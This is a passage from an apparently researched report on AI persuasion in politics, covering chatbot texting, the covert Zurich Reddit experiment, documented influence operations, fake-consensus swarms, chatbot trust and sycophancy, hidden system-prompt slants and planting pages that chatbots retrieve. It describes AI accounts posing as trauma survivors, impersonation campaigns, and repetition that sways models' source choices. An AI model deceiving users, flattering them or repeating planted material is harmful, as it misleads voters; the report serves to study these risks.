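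A chatbot may be able to hold thousands of conversations a day, but its reach also depends on how many voters want to talk to it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign that reported replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more. At those rates, targeting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges.

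A reply also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the people who answer a campaign's texts may already support it. Measuring persuasion would require a randomly chosen control group. Without one, the best available guess comes from paid experiments. If support rose by the five points Chen and colleagues assumed among everyone who replied, texting 100,000 voters would gain the campaign about 85 supporters. If it rose only among people who had long exchanges, the campaign would gain between 9 and 17.

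Low reply rates show that AI texting reaches few people, but campaigns may still benefit from it. Even those small totals could be worth the money if texts are cheap enough. A campaign might also use the conversations to learn which issues worry voters, or to find supporters who need a reminder to vote, even if it persuades no one.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Persuaders have an easier time where people ask for arguments. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider any part of their view. University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written replies there from November 2024 to March 2025.

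In *Can AI Change Your View?*, the team describes how the system worked. It drafted 16 replies to each post, a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a delay, usually of about 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply:

| Reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, using only the post | 17% |
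| AI, also using the author's inferred age, gender, politics and other traits | 18% |
| AI trained on replies that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Ordinary users' replies, for comparison | 3% |

The AI replies succeeded three to six times as often as the average human reply. That average includes careless comments, but AI replies based only on the post also had a higher success rate than 96% of frequent commenters who had already earned at least 30 deltas. Personal information added almost nothing, as in the British experiments, and copying the community's style did not help.

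The researchers assigned posts at random among the three AI versions, but not between AI and humans, so the comparison with human replies is weaker. They also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had answered because someone later deleted them. A delta is a public acknowledgement, from a person who came to have a view challenged, that a reply made them think again. It doesn't show how far their opinion moved or whether the change lasted.

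The accounts also used false identities. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. False identities can make a claim more credible by presenting it as first-hand experience. The Zurich team did not report whether replies with an invented identity earned more deltas than the others, so the experiment doesn't show how much the identities contributed.

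The forum's members had not agreed to take part, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment. The moderators complained to the university, and Reddit's chief legal officer called the project morally and legally wrong. An ethics committee had approved the project, and the team said a researcher had checked every comment for harmful content, but critics objected to the deception itself, especially the use of invented trauma on people seeking an honest argument. The university's ethics commission issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to formally publish the study.

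Linch thinks the experiment's unethical use of deception made it more realistic, since a real manipulator would deceive people too. The experiment is some of the best evidence that AI can persuade people who are not being paid. But everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView promises to consider the replies, and an operator who posts the same arguments under an ordinary news story would not have that advantage.

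### Is real-world AI persuasion missing, or just hard to see?

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in real life as it is in experiments, its effects should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. Tadepalli reasons that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the adverts had worked, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

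This is good evidence against a huge effect, but it can't rule out a modest one. If the Republican adverts persuaded one voter for every $100, the price Chen and colleagues estimated for video adverts, Republicans would have gained about 1.7 million votes, or roughly 1.5% of the total at 2022 midterm turnout. A four-point polling error with other causes could easily hide a gain of that size. And if the adverts changed minds before the final polls, those polls would already have included the gain.

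The adverts are also a poor test of what made AI persuasive in experiments. The large effects there came from long conversations full of facts, while viewers of the adverts saw an ordinary advert, though AI may have produced the pictures or the script. Campaign texting is closer to those conversations, so its low reply rate supports Tadepalli's case more directly.

Those who think small effects are going unnoticed have a good statistical argument. Velez and colleagues estimated that covert persuasion would shift support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point. With 2,566 people in that comparison, the 95% interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Reliably detecting a one-point difference from a single yes-or-no question would take about 78,000 people, so an ordinary opinion poll would be very unlikely to find it. Velez and colleagues note that an effect as small as theirs could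 still matter in a close election.

People can also miss an effect because they don't know that AI is involved. Tadepalli asks whether readers have ever seen a bot change anyone's mind online. The Zurich accounts earned deltas from real people, and the team reports that no forum member voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments. If the researchers hadn't revealed the experiment, people might well have kept believing that humans wrote them. Never having noticed AI change someone's mind is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

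Still, the difficulty of detecting small effects is not evidence that they exist. A one-point shift from AI in a close race could go unnoticed, but if AI already moved whole electorates as far as it moves people in experiments, the effect would probably be noticeable. Linch counts skills such as capturing attention and building relationships as part of persuasion, and rates current AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional. In making that judgement, Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to AI's victories in experiments.

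Tadepalli attributes the gap to participants in experiments volunteering their attention, perhaps holding their views less firmly than other people, and trusting the AI by default. Attention seems to explain much of the gap. On Reddit, unfamiliar accounts persuaded some people who had asked for replies, even without the credibility of a university survey. The evidence on trust is less clear, because the accounts sometimes gained credibility from invented experiences, and Velez and colleagues' participants had used their assistant for only a few weeks.

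## Do influence operations use AI to post more or to pose as others?

An influence operation is a campaign to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Before language models, a large operation needed a large staff. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people during the 2016 US election and published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak. A language model could do much of that writing, and it could also make a false source more convincing, for example by giving an invented journalist fluent English. In the cases documented by researchers and AI companies, operators usually used AI both to produce more text and to pose as others, and some wanted more text mainly to make a false source look real.

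### A fake American newspaper that switched to AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists, but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until 20 September 2023, the operators mostly copied stories word for word from sites such as the right-wing Gateway Pundit and RT, a Russian state broadcaster. Then they began having OpenAI's GPT-3 rewrite stories. The researchers could date the switch because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including some about the political slant they had requested.

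Between April and November 2023, the site published 22,889 articles, or about 650 a week. After the switch, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier earlier months. Output had dropped in the two months just before the switch, so comparing against those months would have exaggerated the gain.

Wack and colleagues also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used a statistical model to estimate what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and then calculated the article's entropy:

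H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. Entropy is zero when an article covers a single topic and rises as it mixes more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so a typical article mixed more topics, but this is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more. The change of sources is better evidence. The operators could use AI to translate Russian state media and add a partisan slant to mainstream news, so they no longer depended on a few sites that already shared their outlook.

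The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn at random from before and after the switch. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their main claims. The older ones did so slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance. Readers found the website about equally credible in both periods, and any real difference was probably less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

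The operators therefore got more articles without making each one more persuasive. They could already copy text for free. AI gave them free text that had the slant they wanted and that nobody could trace with a simple search. Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that the operation changed in other ways at the same time, such as by hiring more people.

Wack and colleagues think most of these articles served as a backdrop for more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. If the researchers are right, the routine articles mattered mainly because they made DC Weekly look like a working newspaper. Nobody has tested whether the yacht story would have spread as far from a site with a tenth as many articles.

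### Borrowing the audience of a real outlet

Posing as a journalist lets an influence operation reach a real newspaper's readers instead of having to find readers for a fake one. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

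The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. OpenAI found that these comments got few likes, views or replies, whereas one of the outlets that ran the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers. The comparison is useful because the same people used the same AI system for both. But long articles differ from comments in more than their apparent source, and the outlet's followers may not have read the articles.

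The outlets also differed in how much credibility they could give a fake author. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site, where anyone can publish without review. It also reports that the Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors and later took down their author pages. Readers may reasonably assume that an editor has checked who a contributor is, so a fake author gains some of the outlet's credibility when an editor accepts their work.

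Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University and worked with Wack on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. He thinks a similar operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago.

AI contributed less to a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time. The operators ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published seems to have been these employees' own research, and having real researchers on staff helped it look genuine. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of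 the operators' false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

Their most successful deception seems to have needed very little text. According to their internal reports, they posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from the country. NPR writes that this appeared to be the widest-reaching influence operation OpenAI had come across. Schools routinely obey education authorities, so impersonating one convincingly mattered more than writing persuasively.

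OpenAI found that campaigns to place false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than campaigns that relied on fake social media accounts. Its investigator Ben Nimmo had said in a 2024 NPR story, carried by LAist, that AI could help operators write more and translate better, but that they would still struggle without a credible way to put the content in front of people. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found that the company's services had not significantly increased those operations' audiences.

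### Why a false name often isn't enough

A false identity does not guarantee an audience either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. Its website listed scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, and some of those were credited to the wrong author. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site, which typically got few views. Some related Telegram channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

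Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) compares nine influence operations that used Claude, the company's model, and rates eight of them on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from category one, where content stays within one community on one platform, to category six, the widest impact.

| Operation | What the operators used AI for | Apparent source | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
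| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | Ordinary citizens | 1 |
| French advertising agency | Many of at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | About 70 local news sites | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | News stories, dossiers and software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | Ordinary users and a news site | 2 |
| Campaign linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Posts and private conversations | A real activist and ordinary Iranians | 2 |
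| Fake news in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | News programmes | 3 |
| Iranian state bodies | Campaign plans and posts | Independent writers and citizens | 3 |
| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reports, testimony and profiles of critics | Human rights groups and about 300 influencer accounts | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts and staff contracts | A local radio station | 4 |

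All eight operations disguised their source, so disguise alone can't explain why some reached more people than others. Volume can't explain it either. The French agency's network published thousands of articles and had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response. The operation with the highest rating used a station that already broadcast on FM radio every day. Investigators have traced that station's creation in 2017 to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, so it didn't build its audience with language models.

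Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content, including on radio and global television. In this unrated case, staff and contractors used Claude to write for Russian state outlets. One matching post on Telegram had about 2,000 views, while other text went out on air. People already followed these outlets' channels, whereas a new local news site with an invented staff is unknown to its readers. A false persona becomes a trusted messenger only if it gains an audience's trust or takes over trust that someone else has earned.

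### Posing as a politician or a friend

Impersonating a real person avoids the need to build a reputation. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) analysed 112 articles by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact about false content that AI had, or might have, helped to make. In 58 cases, the content misrepresented prominent politicians, often with faked video or audio. The most common format in political content showed politicians or other establishment figures announcing policies that did not exist.

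A fake announcement from a politician might lead their supporters to adopt the invented position, as Trump's supporters did with the real positions that Barber and Pope showed them. Opponents might also believe the announcement and think less of the politician, so impersonation can damage a public figure even among people who don't trust them.

Many of these fakes probably did little. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 66 of the 112 entries had little or no potential to cause specific harm, and in 24 of those cases the evidence suggested that too few people had believed the claim for it to cause such harm. Faked video is often easy to refute because fact-checkers can find the original footage. Faked audio is harder to refute because experts often cannot agree whether a recording is fake, or whether AI or a skilled mimic made it.

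The best-known voice impersonation of an official took place in January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Thousands of voters received a call in which an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, so the call used two trusted identities. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning it and said it had cost about $500. Federal regulators fined him $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of state criminal charges.

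Cheap text contributed almost nothing to that call, because anyone could have written the script in a few minutes. AI made the voice cheap to produce. We don't know how many people stayed home because of the call. Getting people not to vote may also be easier than getting them to switch sides, just as a friend's text message seems better at getting someone to vote than at changing whom they vote for.

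The campaign linked to the exiled Iranian group used impersonation on a much smaller and more personal scale. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and hold political conversations in that style with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The account also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 of them.

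Of all the documented cases, this comes closest to combining AI conversation with a trusted messenger. Anthropic rated the campaign only category two on the Breakout Scale, but the scale measures how far content spreads, so a private conversation that changed someone's mind would hardly affect the rating. The case shows that operators can combine the two methods, but there is no evidence of how many contacts changed their views.

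### Could AI personas fake public agreement?

An operator can also try to make an opinion look popular without using a trusted name. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2026 that groups of AI agents, which they call swarms, could do this far better than earlier bots. Those bots tended to repeat themselves and were poor at conversation, while human operators were expensive. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which Schroeder co-wrote, explains that each AI agent can keep a stable identity, remember earlier exchanges and write in its own voice. The agents can join a discussion at different times and adjust to the responses they get, while all pushing the same story.

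Schroeder and colleagues warn that readers may take this apparent agreement as evidence that a view is common and perhaps correct. This is another example of the multiple-source effect, since the agents' varied voices hide the fact that they have the same owner.

How many personas this takes depends on the size of the discussion. Suppose N real comments are visible and a share p of them support the operator's position. To raise the visible share to t, the operator has to add:

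fake comments = N × (t − p) / (1 − t)

If 30 of 100 real comments support a position and the rest oppose it, 40 fake supporting comments make opinion look evenly divided. At the same ratio, it takes four fake comments in a thread of ten and 400,000 in a thread of a million, assuming every comment is equally visible. Fake agreement is therefore easiest to create in local groups and small forums, where each comment is a larger share of what people see.

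*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* argues that most people will go on consuming little political news, which is a reason to doubt that swarms would change opinion much overall. A swarm would mainly reach people who already follow politics closely, and many of them have firm views. People can also know that an opinion is popular without adopting it.

*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* tested a simple version of fake agreement. In the experiment, ChatGPT reworded messages that two real American disinformation campaigns had posted repeatedly. Compared with a control group, people who read the reworded versions thought more of the public agreed with the campaign's broad story. Identical copies did not have this effect, but direct comparisons between reworded and identical messages mostly found no significant difference. This gives some support to the idea that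 AI can make a view look more popular, but much less to the idea that it then changes readers' own opinions.

Real operators have already tried parts of the method. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), OpenAI described a network linked to China that generated both posts and the replies to them, apparently to simulate a spontaneous discussion. The platform aimed at Malaysia managed about 1,000 accounts, and one request to it was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic found no evidence that this operation reached genuine communities. *Cheap Tricks*, by the social network analysis firm Graphika, also found that campaigns based on mass-produced AI content got minimal visible engagement.

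These operations are cruder than the swarms Schroeder and colleagues warn about, so their failure does not refute the warning. The Reddit experiment showed that AI accounts can pass as human in a real forum, though each account argued on its own. Olejnik and colleagues simulated campaigns on a platform with up to 100,000 AI agents, but they set the rules for how the simulated public would respond. They state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

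### What the known cases leave out

Researchers can study only the operations that someone has detected, and operators often get caught because they are careless. DC Weekly's operators published the model's notes. The Russians in Latin America gave OpenAI a record of their work by using ChatGPT to write reports to their bosses. A more careful operator could run an open model privately, so that no AI company could see the prompts.

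Published cases can show what operators do but not how often they do it, because the share of operations that investigators detect is unknown and may differ by type. Suppose 100 operations flooded social media with posts and 100 carefully impersonated real organisations. If investigators caught half of the floods but only a tenth of the impersonations, they would know of 50 floods and 10 impersonations, and flooding would wrongly appear five times as common.

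AI companies also decide which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse. This selection probably overrepresents elaborate identities and unusual uses of AI, because routine comment spam is unlikely to be included. Companies may also want to show that they catch offenders early. In June 2026, an OpenAI post about a China-linked operation described fake accounts that criticised American data centres and OpenAI itself. OpenAI found no sign that the accounts had reached much of an audience, but it has an interest in how the public sees such criticism.

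The low reach of most known operations is also hard to interpret. Anthropic stopped several before they could build an audience, and they might have grown otherwise. But investigators are more likely to notice a campaign that reaches millions. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

Full Fact's cases have a different bias, because its fact-checkers give priority to claims that involve major politicians, spread widely or could cause harm. The 58 fakes of politicians therefore don't show that half of all AI disinformation in Britain impersonates politicians. Full Fact said unequivocally in only 33 of the 112 cases that AI had played a part.

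Operators' own reports of their results are even less reliable. The Russian operators in Latin America, who had reason to exaggerate to the people paying them, claimed credit for events they had not caused. Anthropic could not verify the millions of likes and views that the Malaysian platform's software recorded.

Even accurate figures for reach and engagement don't measure persuasion. People may share a story because they already agree with it, or change their minds after reading one without clicking anything. Russia's Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked people's survey answers to the posts in their Twitter feeds and found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study could have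 missed small effects, and exposure wasn't random, but it shows how a campaign can reach a huge audience without any detectable effect on opinion.

No comparable study exists for the AI-assisted operations of 2025 and 2026. DiResta writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion is still in question. The known cases are better evidence of how operations reach people than of whether they change opinions. AI has made it cheaper to fill a fake newspaper and easier to fool an editor with an invented journalist, but the operations that reached the most people usually relied on a broadcaster, publication or public authority that people already knew.

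## Can a chatbot become a trusted source?

The operators in the previous section borrowed trust from a newspaper, a politician or a friend. A popular chatbot doesn't need to, because people already bring it their questions. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who already used ChatGPT to plan meals and look for work. One September evening, he spent hours going through his midterm ballot with it. He told it which issues mattered to him and asked how the candidates compared, as he might have asked a well-informed friend.

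### How many voters ask chatbots about elections?

NPR counts Johnson among a growing number of voters who research their ballots this way. It cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information. A month later, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

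Anthropic's usage figures from the same autumn look much smaller. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from a single week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for, which is about 25 conversations in a sample of that size. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which counts politics more narrowly, found that about half a percent of American conversations were political. Of those, 3% ended in advice or a recommendation, or about 0.015% of all American conversations.

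Both kinds of figure can be right, because the survey counts people and Anthropic counts conversations. Suppose each user has 100 conversations in the two months before an election, and 0.51% of all conversations are about it. If those conversations were spread randomly among users, the share of users with at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0051)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 40%

If the people who asked about the election did so ten times each, the share would be only about 5%. Counting conversations also gives Johnson's long evening conversation the same weight as a one-line question about a recipe. Someone who uses Claude all day at work adds hundreds of unrelated conversations to the total.

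The survey figure, by contrast, covers searches for any kind of information, so it doesn't show how many people asked about an election. Published accounts also differ on whom it describes. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) gives it as about four in ten of all adults, nearly twice as many people as in NPR's version.

Political use also rises sharply as a vote approaches. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American Claude conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the share in the earlier sample. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that election-related use across all the company's products had just passed 1% in the weeks before that year's vote.

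Most people who asked Claude about the midterms wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. People asking about judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests were much more likely to want help weighing the options or deciding. Voters also told NPR that they relied on chatbots for races with little news coverage. Campaign messages seem to have the most effect in contests like these, so a slanted answer might change many votes for judge, even if it changed few for senator.

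A chatbot can also change a vote without changing any political views. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter who asked Claude how to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican running for mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the city council. The voter already wanted Pratt to lose and relied on Claude for tactical advice.

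### Does familiarity make an assistant more persuasive?

Someone who has gotten good recipes and useful job advice from a chatbot may come to trust it on politics too, much as followers may trust a mostly apolitical creator. Unlike a performer in a parasocial relationship, a chatbot also answers each user personally.

In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how people's views of an assistant change with use. They had 992 people talk to an AI model about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model remembered nothing between sessions, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

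With each session, people felt closer to the model, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation had little effect on these increases. Closeness averaged about 4.2 on the study's scale and rose by about 0.15 points a session, at a similar rate for all three versions, even though people could tell which versions had information about them. Personalisation made people less willing to take advice after the first session. The version with memory had nothing stored at that point, so the researchers suggest that its instructions to personalise may explain the drop.

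By the end of the week, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. But the experiment had no group that went without a chatbot, so some of the changes could have come from thinking about relationships every day or from getting used to the questions. The experiment is also weak evidence about politics, because people who want help with a family quarrel are looking for guidance, whereas many voters already have a party and firm opinions.

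*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) looked more directly at trust and persuasion, using everyday decisions on which people had no prior knowledge. An AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation, and the study varied how warm the assistant was and how far it tailored its case to the person. People who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded by it, but they may have trusted it more because they found its arguments good. Warmth and tailoring did not work by raising trust, so the study doesn't show that building trust makes an assistant more persuasive. People also tended to follow the assistant over the expert even when it had not tailored its case.

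Chatbots can gain trust by agreeing with people. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes research in which sycophantic chatbots validated people's opinions almost 50% more than human judges did, and users trusted these chatbots more than less agreeable ones. Johnson called ChatGPT a "people pleaser" but still spent the evening consulting it. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select information that pushes people further in the direction they already leaned, leaving them more confident but not necessarily better informed.

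People who trust a source because it agrees with them may stop trusting it when it disagrees, which limits its ability to change their minds. A patient manipulator might get around this with a chatbot that agrees with a user on almost everything, then uses the credibility it has earned to argue on one subject. No one knows whether this works on political opinions over months of companionship.

Research on companion AI has focused on how people feel about it. Akbulut and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues in which a relationship-seeking chatbot had some effect on users' attachment to it. Giving the chatbot access to past conversations made people more likely to see it as a friend rather than a tool. Akbulut and colleagues describe outcomes for attachment, enjoyment and wellbeing, but not for political opinion.

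The most relevant political evidence is still the eight-week field experiment. People who had trusted the assistant beforehand shifted their opinions slightly more than others did, but the difference could be due to chance. No experiment seems to have tested whether a companion chatbot that people have relied on for a year can change their politics more than an unfamiliar chatbot can.

### When the owner changes the instructions

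A chatbot's owner can exploit any trust users have in it. Companies guide their chatbots with a system prompt, instructions that users don't normally see and that the company can change for everyone at once. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, which it said had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then published Grok's system prompts and promised tighter checks on changes to them.

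The episode showed that a single edit, made with very little effort, can change what a widely used chatbot tells people. It is weaker evidence that an owner could do this secretly, since users noticed quickly. But a slant that appeared only in answers to political questions would be harder to notice because it would seem less out of place.

Such a slant would also avoid one of the main problems in the eight-week experiment, in which the assistant had to wait for an opening to mention basic income. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot has the most opportunity to persuade when users raise politics themselves, as many did on Election Day. They think independent auditors could detect a change by regularly giving chatbots the same prompts and comparing the answers. But an auditor who asked only about national politics could miss a slant confined to local races.

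The size of the effect is harder to judge. Lin and colleagues' chatbots argued openly for a presidential candidate and moved American supporters of the other candidate by two to four points out of 100. People who believe a chatbot is neutral have less reason to discount what it tells them, and warning people that ChatGPT favoured the other party cut its persuasive effect by about a quarter. Each claim might therefore be more persuasive if the chatbot's slant is hidden. But a chatbot hiding its slant would have to argue less forcefully than Lin and colleagues' did.

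### Planting material for chatbots to find

Outsiders who can't edit a company's system prompt can still publish material that its chatbot may use. Chatbots draw on their training data and, increasingly, on web pages they retrieve while answering a question. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that networks of pro-Kremlin sites were mass-producing articles before generative AI became popular, and that propagandists have since used AI to increase the output of at least one site. Even if hardly anyone visits these sites, their claims could reach people through a chatbot's answers.

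American campaigns seem to have been less prepared to influence chatbots. About six months before the midterms, the news site NOTUS reported that most operatives in both parties had no idea what chatbots would say about whom to vote for, or what to do about answers they disliked.

The effect of planted material depends partly on which sources a model follows when sources conflict. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this on 13 open models. They gave each model pairs of short tables about invented people, buildings and events. The tables in a pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose one version. Because the facts were invented, the models could not rely on what they had learned in training.

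The researchers measured each model's choices without naming any sources, and then again with an invented source attached to each table. They defined source preference as the change in probability:

source preference = P(chooses A, sources named) − P(chooses A, no sources named)

For example, a model might give version A a 50% chance when neither table has a source. If that rises to 60% when A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user, the preference for the agency is 10 percentage points.

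Eleven of the 13 models favoured government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users, and government ranked first overall. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. But repeating a social media user's version was enough to overturn the preference for government. The table shows how much each change shifted the models' preferences, compared with one table from each side.

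| What the models saw against one government table | Average change in preference | Version favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two social media users, each with a copy of the same table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| The same two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |
| One social media user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

A second user's agreement made little difference unless the text also appeared twice. A second copy from the same user worked almost as well as one from a new user. The models therefore responded mainly to repetition rather than to the number of sources.

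Repetition makes claims more believable to people too, but an operator has to get a person's attention each time. A chatbot can process every page its search returns, so the limited attention that holds back mass posting on social media matters much less. The operator instead has to get the pages into the search results or the training data.

Schuster and colleagues also tried to correct the bias. Telling models to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced it, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better. In one small model, training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79% when it chose between government and unattributed information, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government information. Asking a model which source is more credible is a poor way to check for problems, because the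 answer significantly contradicted the model's actual choices in 38 of 195 comparisons.

These results may not apply to the best current chatbots. The tested models are older and much weaker, and they had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step. Search systems can also remove exact copies before they reach a model. A propagandist could use AI to reword each copy, but the experiment didn't test whether reworded copies have the same effect.

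### How often does planted material reach real answers?

Popular chatbots did fairly well in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. In July 2026, the two organizations asked six chatbots 30 questions based on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected a claim that Ukraine had damaged a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR judged that chatbots failed less often than traditional search results, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

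The quarter of chatbot answers that fell short included muddled ones as well as complete failures. Google also objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. The test therefore tells us more about how chatbots handle known propaganda than about how often ordinary users receive it.

A chatbot can pass on an impersonation of a trusted source. In one case, a pro-Russian network spread a video that posed as a report by the French magazine *Le Point* and claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. When asked about the claim, Meta AI replied that it came from a *Le Point* report, and warned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Someone who had never seen the video could have received the claim from a familiar assistant, still attributed to *Le Point*.

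The balance of sources also seems to matter in real systems. Morgan Wack, who led the DC Weekly study, told NPR about a working paper in which inaccurate answers were more common where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. NPR also found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Both findings are correlations, and a subject with few reliable sources may be difficult for other reasons.

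A study in *Nature* suggests that governments can influence models through the media they control. Models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. The study found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. But controlling much of the published text in a language takes far more power than running a few hundred fake websites.

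People who correct false claims can use the same route. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. Companies can also bypass the open web for some questions that have an official source, but no such source exists for whether a candidate would make a good judge. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says that ChatGPT now gets registration deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, which compiles them with election officials.

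Obscure contests are therefore the easiest to target, and they are also the ones in which voters most often ask Claude to help them decide. If five web pages discuss a candidate for judge, three planted pages would make up more than a third of the material available to a chatbot, while three more pages about a presidential candidate would hardly matter.

### From the answer to the voter

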